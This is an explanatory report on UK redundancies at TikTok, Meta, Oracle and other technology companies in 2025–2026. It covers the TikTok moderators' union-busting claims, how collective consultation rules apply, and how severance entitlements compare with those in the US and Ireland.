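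The cuts were in trust and safety, the department that keeps pornography, violence and terrorist material off the platform. According to Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, moderators looked at thousands of videos a day and often had as little as six seconds to decide on each. Foxglove, a non-profit that supports both claims, says staff first organised because of changes to working hours and sick pay.

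### From new jobs to job cuts

On 9 June 2025 TikTok (2025) announced that it would create more than 500 jobs in the UK that year, bringing its workforce there to 3,000. On 22 August it told trust and safety staff in London that it planned to cut 439 posts. The Independent reported that the work would go to other European offices and outside contractors.

Moderators were due to start voting on 29 August on whether TikTok should recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU). Recognition would have given the union the right to negotiate for them. CWU's *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies "Union Busting" And "Putting Millions At Risk"* said that hundreds of the London staff were already members. If the union had won recognition before the cuts, TikTok would have had to consult it about them.

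The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked TikTok to explain how it would protect users with fewer staff. In a letter of 7 November, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, Ali Law, said the evidence suggested that AI, contractors and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. The MPs complained that the company had not shared the data behind this claim, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

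TikTok was still telling MPs that the cuts were only proposals. But a Sky News report republished by Newsio said more than 400 people had already signed agreements to leave and only five were still in consultation. The CWU's John Chadfield said they had handed in their laptops and passes.

Law defended the company's account before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March 2026. Law said that some people had signed settlements by the time of the letter, while others were still being consulted (*Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, hearing transcript, 2026). The cuts were complete by the end of 2025.

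Both accounts could be true, since consulting five people still counts as consultation. But that consultation could do little for the 400 who had already agreed to leave. Whether TikTok met its legal duty would depend on what it discussed with employee representatives before people signed.

### The protection for union members

Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was that the employee belonged to an independent union or took part in its activities. The activities must have been outside working hours or at a time the employer allowed. Selecting someone for a genuine redundancy because of their union activity, while keeping colleagues in similar jobs, is also automatically unfair.

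This protection has no minimum service requirement. A moderator hired in early 2025 could bring such a claim that December, even though an ordinary unfair dismissal claim then required two years' service. But length of service affects who has to prove the reason for the dismissal. In *Maund v Penwith District Council* (1984), the Court of Appeal held that an employee who qualifies for an ordinary claim needs only some evidence of a union motive, and the employer must then prove its real reason. An employee with shorter service has to prove the union motive.

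The first group of moderators also allege unlawful detriment, which *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts* explains as unfair treatment of a worker for using a protected employment right. They allege that TikTok did this by putting them at risk of redundancy, before it dismissed anyone. They would have to show that this harmed them and produce some evidence that TikTok's main purpose was to deter or punish union activity. TikTok would have to show what its purpose was.

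### The moderators' claim

Lawyers for two moderators wrote to TikTok in December 2025, and in January 2026 TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* reported a tribunal claim for three former employees. TikTok called the claim "baseless". The company describes the cuts as part of a global reorganisation to use technology for more of the moderation and concentrate the rest at fewer sites.

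The timing is the moderators' best evidence. TikTok announced the cuts a week before the vote and less than eleven weeks after it promised to expand in the UK. Their other evidence is weaker. Stella Caram, Foxglove's head of legal, said TikTok had promised in June to hire hundreds more moderators, but TikTok's announcement didn't say what the new jobs were. The company could have planned to recruit engineers and sales staff while closing a moderation team.

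Foxglove also cites internal documents from May 2025 containing plans to continue human moderation in London until at least the end of that year. TikTok completed the cuts at the end of 2025, so the documents don't contradict its account as clearly as Foxglove suggests.

TikTok can point out that it was cutting moderators well before the vote. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported planned cuts in October 2024, in *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, and TikTok gave a similar explanation then. But the CWU already represented 200 TikTok workers and hundreds in London were organising, so the earlier cuts do not rule out a union motive.

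TikTok also cut jobs elsewhere, including in Berlin and south-east Asia, where a London vote could not have been the reason. About a third of the affected London roles were in a team that did work such as labelling data for AI, according to Law's letter to MPs, reported by DIGIT. Law later said technical progress had overtaken this work.

The share of removals that TikTok attributes to automation rose from 80% in October 2024 to more than 97% in the second quarter of 2026 (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). This makes it plausible that the company needs fewer moderators. But the share doesn't measure how much harmful material the software misses, and a tribunal might want to see the tests that TikTok says it ran before making the changes.

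The moderators say the work has gone to cheaper staff abroad or to software that does it worse. Some told Sky News that young people might see more harmful content as a result (Carroll, 2025, *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'*). Neither point would defeat TikTok's case by itself, because the London jobs could still be redundant. The argument is useful mainly as evidence of motive, because a tribunal may be readier to infer that TikTok had another reason if its reasons for choosing software are unconvincing.

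A bigger legal difficulty is that TikTok cut almost the whole department, including people who had nothing to do with the union. In *Carrington v Therm-A-Stor* (1983), an employer dismissed 20 workers because a union had asked for recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the protection did not cover these dismissals, because the employer was reacting to the union's request and not to anything the individual workers had done.

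Parliament later protected employees who campaign or vote for union recognition under a statutory procedure. This would help the TikTok moderators if their vote was part of that procedure, but each claimant would still need to link their dismissal to their own support for the union.

The tribunal may also find mixed motives. Suppose TikTok had already decided to close the London team to save money, and managers then brought the announcement forward by two months to stop the vote. The main reason for the dismissals would arguably still be to save money, although the rushed announcement might count as a detriment. The most useful evidence for TikTok would therefore be a dated record of the decision to close the team, with reasons, from before the union sought a vote.

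### The analysts and the AI jobs

The second claim, lodged by early February 2026, concerns a much smaller group and may be easier to prove. Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* describes four "content quality analysts" who checked the work of outsourced moderators overseas and trained them. They were not among the staff due to vote in August, but they had openly supported the campaign by sharing union messages on Lark, TikTok's internal messaging system, and using union banners as profile pictures.

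In September 2025 TikTok said it would replace their team with a new team of "AI Data Operations Specialists", and told all the analysts to apply. Foxglove says the job description was almost identical except for an "AI element", although the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools. TikTok rejected every union member who applied and gave jobs only to non-members. The 11 people left in the old team all belonged to the union, and TikTok confirmed their redundancy on 1 December.

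If Foxglove's account is right, it closely fits the rule on selection for redundancy, because the tribunal can compare people in the same team who stayed with those who left. Suppose 20 equally good analysts, 11 of them union members, applied for nine jobs. If TikTok had chosen at random, the chance of all nine jobs going to non-members would have been one in 167,960. Foxglove does not say how many people applied, and with only one or two vacancies the same pattern would be much weaker evidence.

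TikTok would have to show that union membership was not the main reason for its choices. Interview scores based on criteria fixed in advance would help, especially if the scorers didn't know who belonged to the union. Their lack of knowledge may be hard to prove, because the applicants had union banners beside their names on the company's messaging system.

Past performance ratings might not settle the matter either. Lynda Ouazar, one of the four, says she was a top performer and that managers began to question her work only after she became active in the union. If so, low ratings from those managers could be part of her complaint. Cloete (2026) reported in *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* that the claim also alleges harassment and bullying.

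TikTok could argue that the new jobs needed different skills, and that it no longer needed as many people to train moderators. Law told MPs that some of the jobs TikTok cut had involved training teams to interpret its content rules. But if the new team does nearly the same work, the company still has to explain why none of the union members was suitable for it.

### What the claimants could win

The moderators have asked the tribunal to order TikTok to give them their jobs back and compensate them for lost pay, The Independent reported. A tribunal can order reinstatement after any unfair dismissal, but it has to consider whether this is practicable, and such orders are rare. It can also order re-engagement in a comparable job. Re-engagement looks more realistic for the analysts than for moderators whose department has largely gone, because TikTok created a team doing work similar to the analysts'.

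An employer that refuses to comply normally has to pay an additional award of 26 to 52 weeks' pay. The main financial advantage of proving a union motive is a higher minimum basic award, which was £8,763 for dismissals in late 2025. The table shows the effect for a moderator on £24,000 a year with three years' service, all between the ages of 22 and 40.

| | Ordinary unfair dismissal | Dismissal for union activity |
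|---|---|---|
| Basic award | £1,385 | £8,763 |
| Limit on compensatory award | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| Additional award if the employer refuses to take the employee back | £12,000 to £24,000 | £12,000 to £24,000 |

If the job really was redundant, the tribunal deducts any redundancy payment the moderator has already received. Compensation for detriment is separate. It has no legal maximum and can include a sum for injury to feelings.

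### The redundancy terms

Novara Media's *Inside TikTok's Mass Sacking* reported that TikTok was offering staff who earned only £24,000 a redundancy package below the industry standard. The company does not appear to have published its terms for London, so it is not possible to say how far below.

The dismissals that TikTok completed in 2025 came under the limits in force before 6 April 2026. The cap on weekly pay was £719 (£37,388 a year), so it did not affect a moderator earning £24,000. With three years' service, that moderator was entitled to at least £1,385 in statutory redundancy pay and another £1,385 for three weeks' notice.

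The limit on protective awards made more difference. If TikTok had failed to consult properly, the same moderator could have received at most 90 days' pay, or £5,934. For a dismissal after the April change, the maximum would be £11,868.

More than 400 people reportedly signed settlement agreements, which may explain why so few have gone to a tribunal. A valid agreement would bar an unfair dismissal claim even if the employee later learned of evidence about the union.

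Chadfield called the documents "mutual termination" agreements, and that wording could also matter. In *Birch v University of Liverpool* (1985), two employees retired early under a scheme that required their employer's consent. The Court of Appeal held that they had left by mutual agreement and had not been dismissed, so they had no right to statutory redundancy pay.

### The claims in late 2026

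Neither claim appears to have led to a published ruling by early December 2026. Elton's Big Issue article of 12 November still described the dismissed workers as "fighting back". The delay is not surprising, because some tribunals are setting hearing dates far ahead.

Few other former staff are likely to join them, because the time limit for contacting Acas was still three months for jobs that ended in 2025. Someone who left on 31 December had until 30 March 2026.

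TikTok does not appear to have announced another large round of UK redundancies in 2026, though smaller cuts could easily have gone unreported. It did cut jobs in Dublin. In August, The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff* (2026) quoted a worker there who called the consultation a "box-ticking exercise". The worker said AI use had increased markedly but did not think it was the main cause of the cuts. According to the worker, TikTok told staff that the workload had fallen and was not expected to recover.

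## Meta, Oracle and other US employers: what is known about their UK staff

The American companies that made the largest job cuts of 2026 have disclosed much less about their UK staff than TikTok did. Meta is the best documented of them, but it has not published how many UK jobs it cut or what it offered the staff affected.

### Meta's announcement

Meta told its staff on 23 April that it would lay off about 10% of them, nearly 8,000 people, on 20 May. It would also close about 6,000 vacancies. Janelle Gale, the head of human resources, wrote in a memo that Meta would normally have worked out more of the details first, but the news had leaked. Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026) printed the memo in full.

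Meta had already made smaller cuts that year. According to Quartz, it cut 10% to 15% of staff at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, in January, and about 700 jobs across at least five divisions in March.

In its April memo, Meta promised US staff 16 weeks' base pay, two more weeks for each year of employment, and 18 months of health insurance. It said packages elsewhere would be "similar but vary by country, as will local timelines and processes". IBTimes UK's *Meta Severance Revealed* reported in May that the company had given no firm figures for staff outside the United States.

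Two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff that Meta was moving another 7,000 people into AI teams. The first layoff emails went out in Singapore at 4am on 20 May. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article written as they went out, reported that staff in Britain would hear early that morning.

### Whether British staff lost their jobs on 20 May

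Meta could not lawfully have ended a large number of British jobs on 20 May. It would have had to start collective consultation by 20 April if it proposed 20 to 99 redundancies at one UK site, or by 5 April if it proposed 100 or more, but it did not confirm the cuts to staff until 23 April. It also could not have given anyone notice on 20 May unless the consultation had already finished.

British staff most likely learned on 20 May that they were at risk of redundancy, with any dismissals following in the summer. Gale's reference to local timelines fits this, as does Meta's practice in Ireland, where staff received emails describing them as "potentially impacted", according to RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses*. But no published report appears to confirm what happened in Britain.

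The British email does not appear to be public either. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, published the American one, in which Meta told each recipient that "your role has been eliminated". Meta immediately put them on a "non-working notice period", deactivated their badges and removed their access to its systems. If Meta used the same words in London, it was announcing a final decision to staff it still had to consult.

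Even if Meta sent a more careful email in Britain, it may have started consulting too late. Under the *Fujitsu Siemens* ruling, the duty to consult arises once the parent company has identified the subsidiary where it may cut jobs. Meta must have done that before it chose which British staff to email. In *Haycocks*, the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer could score staff before consulting them if it remained willing to change the result, but that case involved only two jobs. Representatives in a large round of redundancies could argue that Meta should have consulted them before it had a list of names.

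The 7,000 moves into AI teams raise a separate question about fairness. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that people who joined the new teams would be safe from the layoffs and could not refuse the move. If Meta filled some of those posts in London days before the layoffs, an engineer it then selected for redundancy could reasonably ask why it had not considered them for one. It is not known how many of the 7,000 were in Britain.

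If Meta began consulting about 100 or more London jobs on 20 May, the first of them could end on 4 July. If it gave notice on 4 July to an engineer with six years' service, the six weeks' statutory notice would have expired on 15 August, and the time limit for an unfair dismissal claim would have passed on 14 November. With three months' contractual notice, the job would have ended on 4 October, after the time limit rose to six months, so the engineer could still claim until 3 April 2027.

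### How many UK jobs Meta cut

A Meta spokesperson declined to tell Human Resources Online which regions and roles were affected (*Meta plans to cut about 10% of its workforce*). Meta had still not published a full regional breakdown after the emails went out, according to People Matters' *Meta promises no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 after cutting 8,000 jobs*.

The size of Meta's British workforce gives a rough idea of how many UK jobs were affected. Facebook's UK company employed an average of 5,679 people in 2024, down from 6,338 the year before, according to the accounts covered in City AM's *Facebook cuts 660 UK jobs as revenue nears record*. A ten per cent cut would be about 570 jobs. But Meta did not cut the same share everywhere. In Ireland it emailed roughly 350 people, almost a fifth of its 1,800 staff there, and a fifth of the British workforce would be about 1,100 people.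 The UK headcount may also have changed since 2024.

These figures are illustrations, and the true number could be outside that range. But the 45-day minimum probably applied, because Meta would have had to cut fewer than 2% of its UK staff to keep its British total below 100.

It also had a strong financial reason to consult. Facebook UK paid £923.8 million in wages and salaries in 2024, an average of about £163,000 per person. That average probably includes bonuses, some of which would not count towards a week's pay, so the estimates below may be too high. On £163,000 a year, the maximum protective award is about £80,600 per person, or £46 million for 570 people. Keeping all 570 on full salary for 45 days would cost about £11.5 million.

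The same accounts record a further £973.9 million for share-based payments, or about £171,000 per person, which is more than the average wage. This is an accounting cost and may differ considerably from what staff received, but it suggests that many Meta employees had more to lose in unvested shares than in redundancy pay. In the United States, Meta let people keep the shares that vested up to their termination date. If it did the same in Britain, staff could have gained valuable shares during the weeks of consultation and notice, since £171,000 a year is about £43,000 a quarter.

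### The union drive

In May, about a week before the layoffs, RTÉ's *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* reported that some of Meta's UK staff had started a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union, which also represents the TikTok moderators. They recruited through a website called Leanin.uk.

Eleanor Payne, a UTAW organiser, complained of "devastating job cuts, draconian surveillance" and of staff having to train the systems meant to replace them. The surveillance was a program Meta installed on US employees' laptops that recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots to train AI. IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* reported that European staff were exempt because of data protection law.

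Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, interviewed a London employee who helped start the union drive and changed their name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep". The employee said that until recently most colleagues had accepted the risk of a layoff as a fair exchange for high pay. By mid-June hundreds had signed up, and the employee believed that 500 would be enough for recognition.

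That is probably too optimistic. Five hundred is close to a tenth of Facebook UK's workforce, and a union generally needs a tenth of the workers in the group it wants to represent just to apply for statutory recognition. If the employer doesn't agree, the union normally still has to show majority support, usually in a ballot.

If the union were recognised, Meta would have to consult it on the next large round of cuts, instead of consulting representatives elected for that round. A union with several years of records could more easily compare the terms with those of earlier rounds. Recognition would probably have come too late for the people Meta emailed on 20 May, since the union drive was only a few weeks old in June.

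Those employees would also find it harder than the TikTok moderators to argue that their employer cut their jobs because of the union. TikTok announced its cuts a week before a recognition vote, while Meta announced its cuts before the union drive became public. An individual organiser might still have a claim if Meta selected them for redundancy because of their union activity.

### The second round that Meta cancelled

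In April, Business Today reported that Meta was expected to cut perhaps another 10% of its workforce later in the year. On 20 May, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that the company did not expect any more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

According to a Reuters investigation summarised in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg and senior managers drew up a plan in January called Project OT, for "Organization Transformation". They explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% and giving the work to AI agents, with a first wave of layoffs in May and a second in November. One human resources executive projected total cuts at least as large as the roughly 25% Meta had made three years earlier.

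Zuckerberg called off the planning for November on the night of 19 May, hours before the first emails went out. Reuters could not establish why. One possible reason is that Meta's data showed its AI agents were producing far more code but few additional features.

A November round would have been awkward in Britain, because many of the dismissals would probably have come under the 2027 unfair dismissal rules. The limit on compensation matters more at Meta than at most employers, because under the 2026 rules someone on £163,000 can be awarded at most £123,543, or about nine months' gross pay.

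Zuckerberg's assurance covered only company-wide layoffs in 2026, so Meta could still close a single team in London or plan another large round for 2027.

The Project OT documents could also matter to people who lost their jobs in May. If a document from March listed London teams and target numbers, representatives could use it to argue that consultation should have begun then. Planning that began in January does not prove that Meta was already proposing redundancies in Britain.

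### Oracle's "last working day"

Oracle emailed staff on 31 March to say that it had eliminated their roles and that "today is your last working day". Some US employees lost access to its systems as early as 3am Pacific time, before the email arrived, according to IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers*.

City AM's *Oracle chops headcount as AI reshapes Big Tech workforce* traced the 30,000 in that headline to a single employee, who had noticed a sharp fall in active users on Oracle's internal Slack. The later Layoffs.fyi figure was close to 21,000. Oracle had about 162,000 full-time staff in May 2025, so the two figures imply cuts of about 19% and 13%.

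We can learn nothing about Britain from either figure. Greenberg's *Oracle Announces “Significant” Layoffs As AI Pressures Squeeze* and Computer Weekly's *What’s driving Oracle’s latest job cuts?* covered the layoffs for British technology readers, but neither gave a UK number, UK terms or any account of consultation. Most of their detail came from the American email and LinkedIn posts by laid-off staff.

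Even in the United States, the last working day given in the email was evidently not the last day of employment for some Oracle staff. Oracle filed a public notice covering 491 people who worked in its Seattle offices or remotely in Washington state. *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that those layoffs took effect on 1 June, two months after the email.

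In Britain, whether jobs ended immediately could make a large difference to what staff are owed, because Oracle sent its emails on 31 March, six days before the maximum protective award doubled. Suppose Oracle made at least 100 redundancies at one UK site without consulting anyone, including an engineer on £90,000. If it ended all the jobs on 31 March, the engineer's maximum award would be 90 days' pay, or £22,253. If it sent everyone home that day but employed them until their notice ended in May, the maximum would be 180 days' pay, or £44,505. If Oracle instead treated 31 March as the start of a proper consultation, it could not have ended the first job before 15 May and would owe no protective award.

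Oracle followed formal procedures elsewhere in Europe. It notified the Irish government of collective redundancies, according to RTÉ's *Fears for 150 Irish-based jobs at Oracle*. Eurofound, the EU agency that monitors large job cuts, recorded about 526 dismissals in Romania that Oracle announced on 25 June. Oracle probably followed the equivalent British rules too, but this is an inference.

More than 600 laid-off Oracle workers signed a letter in April asking for higher severance and longer health cover. They came from several countries and had found each other through a Slack channel. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, Bansal reported, so they sent those too, without success.

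Oracle would have had to discuss the terms with employee representatives if it proposed 20 or more redundancies at one British site. It could still have refused to pay more, but the discussion would have happened before anyone lost their job, when Oracle might have wanted staff to sign settlement agreements.

### What the American formulas would pay in Britain

Oracle offered US staff four weeks' base pay for the first year of service and one week for each additional year, up to 26 weeks. Part years of at least six months counted as full years. Block, an American payments company that laid off nearly half its workforce, offered 20 weeks' pay plus one week per year of service, six months' health cover and $5,000.

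Meta's offer was less generous than the headlines suggested. In its layoff email, Meta told staff they would get 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks per year of service, "minus your notice period". IBTimes UK noted that the law in California already required about eight of the 16 weeks.

The table applies each formula to three British employees on £90,000 a year: the engineer with six years' service, the colleague with 23 months, and the 45-year-old with twelve years. It is only an illustration, because none of these companies is known to have used its American formula in the UK.

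| | 23 months' service | Six years' service | Twelve years' service, aged 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British legal minimum, including statutory notice | £1,731 | £14,891 | £31,283 |
| Oracle's US formula | £8,654 | £15,577 | £25,962 |
| Block's US formula | £36,346 | £45,000 | £55,385 |
| Meta's US formula, including notice | £31,154 | £48,462 | £69,231 |

Under Oracle's formula, the engineer would get £686 more than British law guarantees, and the 45-year-old would get £5,321 less. Oracle could not lawfully pay the 45-year-old so little, so it would have to top up the package or pay for notice separately. With separate notice pay, the engineer would get £25,962 and the 45-year-old £46,731.

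Under Meta's formula, the engineer would receive more than three times the legal minimum. A longer notice period would not increase the total, because Meta would subtract the notice pay. The tax due would depend on how much of the total the company has to treat as notice pay, all of which is taxable. With six weeks' notice, the payment on top would be £38,077, of which £8,077 is above the tax-free limit. With three months' contractual notice, worth £22,500, the payment on top would fall to £25,962, all of it within the limit. Slightly more of the total would be tax-free with the shorter notice.

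Meta also required laid-off US staff to sign a separation agreement to get severance, and planned to email it to them the same day. In Britain, it could require a signed agreement only for the £33,571 that the engineer on six weeks' notice would get above the legal minimum.

American and British practice differ most for employees with short service. An employee with 23 months' service would get 18 weeks' pay under Meta's formula, compared with one week under British law. Because the British minimum is so low, "similar but vary by country" could describe a very wide range of packages.

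### Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and Snap

Reports on the other large American employers mostly give worldwide or US figures. By April, Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs and Microsoft was offering voluntary buyouts to thousands of long-serving employees, according to City AM's *Meta to cut 8,000 jobs as AI spending soars*. The British share cannot be worked out from either number.

When Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, it offered 90 days' full pay and benefits as well as severance. If it offered the same in Britain and kept people employed for the 90 days, that period would cover the 45-day minimum consultation and some notice. The engineer would earn £22,253 over those 90 days, before any redundancy payment.

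IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) reports that Salesforce, which makes business software, gave notice of 133 layoffs in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue, effective on 5 October. The British news about Google in Bansal's article is that staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, voted in May to unionise because they objected to military uses of AI. The article does not connect the vote with redundancies in Britain.

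Snap, which owns Snapchat, announced layoffs in 2026. Its British arm employed an average of only 395 people in 2024, down from 437 the year before. A 5% cut there would affect 19 or 20 people. If they all worked at one site, the difference between 19 and 20 could determine whether Snap had to consult collectively and notify the government.

### Why American cuts are easier to trace

The local figures for Salesforce and Oracle come from notices under the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires larger employers to give advance notice of many mass layoffs. These notices are often public, so it is easier to find out how many people Oracle laid off in Washington state (491) than how many it laid off in Reading.

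British employers give the government similar information on form HR1, but the government publishes only totals, not each company's numbers. Each employee representative also gets a copy of the form, so an engineer at Meta or Oracle who wants to know how many UK jobs the company proposed to cut could start by asking a representative.

One company's redundancies can be hard to see in the totals for all employers. In 2024–25, the year before the cuts described here, employers gave notice of 3,715 mass redundancy programmes covering 267,800 proposed job cuts, an average of 72 per programme. These figures come from the law firm TWM Solicitors and appear in Startups Magazine's *UK layoffs rise amid AI surge and Employment Rights Bill*. The magazine reported a 5% annual rise in programmes, but the previous total it gave, 3,456, implies a rise of 7.5%.

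A Meta round of 570 jobs would be about 0.2% of that annual total. Nobody could tell from a sharp rise in a later HR1 total whether technology companies were responsible. The largest proportional increase in 2024–25 was in public administration, health and education, where notifications rose by 19%.

HR1 figures count proposed redundancies, so they include some people who will move to another post in the company and others who will keep their jobs because the employer changes its plans. They also leave out rounds of fewer than 20 redundancies, so they miss most cuts at startups and at companies with several small offices.

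The Office for National Statistics estimates redundancies from a household survey, which can pick up these smaller rounds. It also breaks the results down by industry, but the most relevant category, information and communication, is a poor match for the technology sector. The category includes publishing, broadcasting and telecoms as well as software, and it leaves out technology workers in other industries, such as programmers laid off by banks. The survey is also too small to measure redundancies in a single industry precisely, and its results cannot be used to identify employers.

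Company accounts name the employer, but they are published late. A private company normally has nine months after its financial year ends to file them, so Facebook UK's accounts for 2026 may not appear until September 2027. They will probably understate the effect of the May cuts, because the headcount is an average for the year. If 570 people left in mid-August, the 2026 average would fall by only about 210. Meta similarly attributed the drop in its 2024 headcount to changes made the year before. Hiring can also obscure redundancies, because the accounts show how many people the company employed, not how many it dismissed.

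## How UK entitlements compare with those of other countries

In August, IBTimes UK presented its article on the year's technology job cuts as a guide to how UK redundancy payouts compare. Etsy, Google, Salesforce and Zillow had all announced cuts in the first week of that month. Such comparisons often mix what the law guarantees with what a company chose to pay.

US federal law doesn't require employers to pay severance, while British law entitles the engineer to £4,506 in statutory redundancy pay. Employers in either country can pay more than the law requires. Etsy, for example, promised the people it laid off at least 16 weeks' severance, which would be £27,692 on the engineer's £90,000 salary, about six times the British statutory payment. It makes more sense to compare Etsy's 16 weeks with the eight-week minimum that KPMG set for its UK staff this year than with the statutory payment.

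### What American law requires

Under US federal law, severance pay is a matter of agreement between employer and employee. Most American employees also work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason or notice.

The main exception is the WARN Act, which requires at least 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs (RTÉ, *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports*). It generally applies to employers with at least 100 staff. They must give notice if they close a site and at least 50 people lose their jobs, or if they lay off either 500 or more people at one site or at least 50 who make up a third or more of its staff. The Act probably explains why Oracle's layoffs in Washington state did not take effect until 62 days after the company's "last working day" email.

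An employer that gives no notice can owe each person up to 60 days' pay and benefits. For the engineer, the pay would be about £14,835, close to the £14,891 that British law guarantees in redundancy and notice pay combined.

The amounts are much further apart for other people. In Britain, the 45-year-old with twelve years' service is entitled to at least £31,283 and the colleague with 23 months to only £1,731. The WARN Act would give both the same 60 days. In a smaller layoff that the Act doesn't cover, US federal law would give them nothing.

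Some US states require more. Since 2023, New Jersey has required large employers making mass layoffs to give 90 days' notice and pay each worker a week's wages for every full year of service. The engineer would get six weeks' full salary there, or £10,385, more than twice the capped British payment.

### What American companies chose to pay

*Etsy lays off 12% of workforce as part of restructuring plan* (McLymore, 2026) reported that Etsy was cutting about 220 people, mostly in product and engineering. Those laid off would get extra severance for longer service and help with healthcare for up to 12 months. Etsy could evidently afford this, because it disclosed in the same filing that it had approval to buy back up to another $2 billion of its shares.

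Etsy's terms would give the engineer £27,692 plus whatever the company adds for six years' service. Block's formula would give £45,000.

Headline figures are hard to compare because some are minimums and others are maximums. The 39 weeks at Microsoft reported in Tilo's *Microsoft's redundancy package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* (2026) is a maximum, and IBTimes UK's *Oracle vs Microsoft vs Salesforce Severance Packages* (2026) compares it with maximums of 30 weeks at Salesforce and 26 at Oracle. Few people reach a maximum like Oracle's, which takes 23 years' service to earn. The engineer would get nine weeks under Oracle's formula. Someone with short service might well do better with Etsy, which pays at least 16 weeks, than with Microsoft.

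The UK statutory maximum is 30 weeks' pay, compared with 26 at Oracle, but the cap on weekly pay limits it to £22,530. Twenty-six weeks of the engineer's actual salary is almost exactly twice that amount.

### Ireland

Ireland and Romania are both in the European Union, which has common rules on consulting staff before large redundancies but none on how much to pay them. Eurofound's *Statutory regulations on severance pay in Europe (info sheet)* (2015) explained that each member state decides the amount, and that Finland and Sweden had no statutory severance. Britain's consultation rules also come from EU law, so the procedures in the three countries look alike though the payments differ.

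Meta's plan to cut about 350 Irish jobs was proportionally double its worldwide cut, according to RTÉ. The cuts were expected to leave the company with just under 1,500 people in Ireland, according to Eurofound's *Meta, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). Meta had already cut around 840 Irish jobs in 2022 and 2023. Another 15 came under threat in March 2026 because of the company's use of AI, according to RTÉ's *Around 350 Irish-based jobs under threat at Meta*.

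Meta does not appear to have published its Irish terms, so this comparison uses the legal minimum. Ireland's Department of Enterprise gives this as two weeks' pay per year of service plus one bonus week, with weekly pay capped at €600. As in Britain, employees need two years' service to qualify. The engineer would get 13 weeks at €600, or €7,800. At an assumed rate of €1.15 to the pound, that is about £6,783, roughly 50% more than the British payment. The Irish weekly cap is lower, at about £522, but the engineer would be paid for more than twice as many weeks.

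The British formula pays more for years worked at older ages, so an older worker's entitlement can exceed the Irish one. Someone whose last twenty years of work all came after turning 41 would get £22,530 in Britain and €24,600 (about £21,391) in Ireland. Unlike Britain, Ireland also counts service beyond twenty years.

Irish notice periods are shorter. An employee with between five and ten years' service is entitled to four weeks, according to *Minimum Notice*, a guide from the Workplace Relations Commission, the state body that handles employment complaints. Four weeks of the engineer's salary is £6,923, compared with £10,385 for six weeks in Britain. Adding notice pay to redundancy pay reverses the comparison, with totals of about £13,706 in Ireland and £14,891 in Britain.

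A company with offices on both sides of the Irish border would owe slightly more in Northern Ireland than in the Republic. *Issue the correct periods of notice*, an official guide for Northern Ireland businesses, gives the same notice scale as in Britain, and Northern Ireland's weekly cap is £783. The engineer's legal minimum in Belfast is therefore £15,083.

### Irish consultation and its penalties

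An Irish employer has to consult about far fewer redundancies if the workplace is small. The Workplace Relations Commission's *Collective Redundancies* (2024) sets these thresholds, counted over any 30 consecutive days:

| Employees normally at the establishment | Redundancies that require consultation |
|---|---|
| 21 to 49 | 5 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 |
| 100 to 299 | 10% of staff |
| 300 or more | 30 |

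A company cutting six jobs in a 40-person office has to consult collectively in Dublin but not in Manchester. At a site with more than 300 staff, though, a single round of 25 redundancies would require collective consultation in Britain but not in Ireland.

An Irish employer must start consulting at least 30 days before it gives anyone notice, whereas a British employer must start at least 30 or 45 days before the first job ends. If Meta began its Irish consultation on 20 May, it could not have given notice before 19 June, and an engineer with six years' service would have remained employed until at least 17 July.

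Ireland's penalties for breaking these rules are lower than Britain's. The Workplace Relations Commission can award each employee up to four weeks' pay per breach, and its guide lists three breaches: failing to consult, withholding required information, and dismissing people too soon after notifying the minister. Even if an employer committed all three, the engineer could get no more than twelve weeks' pay (£20,769), which is less than half the British maximum of £44,505.

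A company that dismisses people too soon can also face a criminal fine of up to €250,000. In a case the size of Meta's, the maximum fine would be about €714 for each of the 350 people, or less than two days' pay for the engineer. Such fines may be very rare. In November 2022 a minister told the Irish parliament that there had been none in the period a member had asked about (Oireachtas, 2022).

The risk of unfair dismissal claims gives Irish employers a stronger reason than British ones to pay more than the minimum. In Business Post's *Tech giants advised to give Irish workers generous redundancy payouts*, Barry Walsh of the law firm Fieldfisher said these claims have a relatively high chance of success, so generous packages are often better for the company. He was commenting on an earlier round of cuts, but the reasoning still applies. An Irish award can reach two years' pay, while the maximum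 in Britain is one year's pay until the end of 2026.

Many staff seem willing to take such an offer. One TikTok worker in Dublin told The Irish Times that many colleagues had chosen the company's package this summer because of the constant instability of working there.

### Romania

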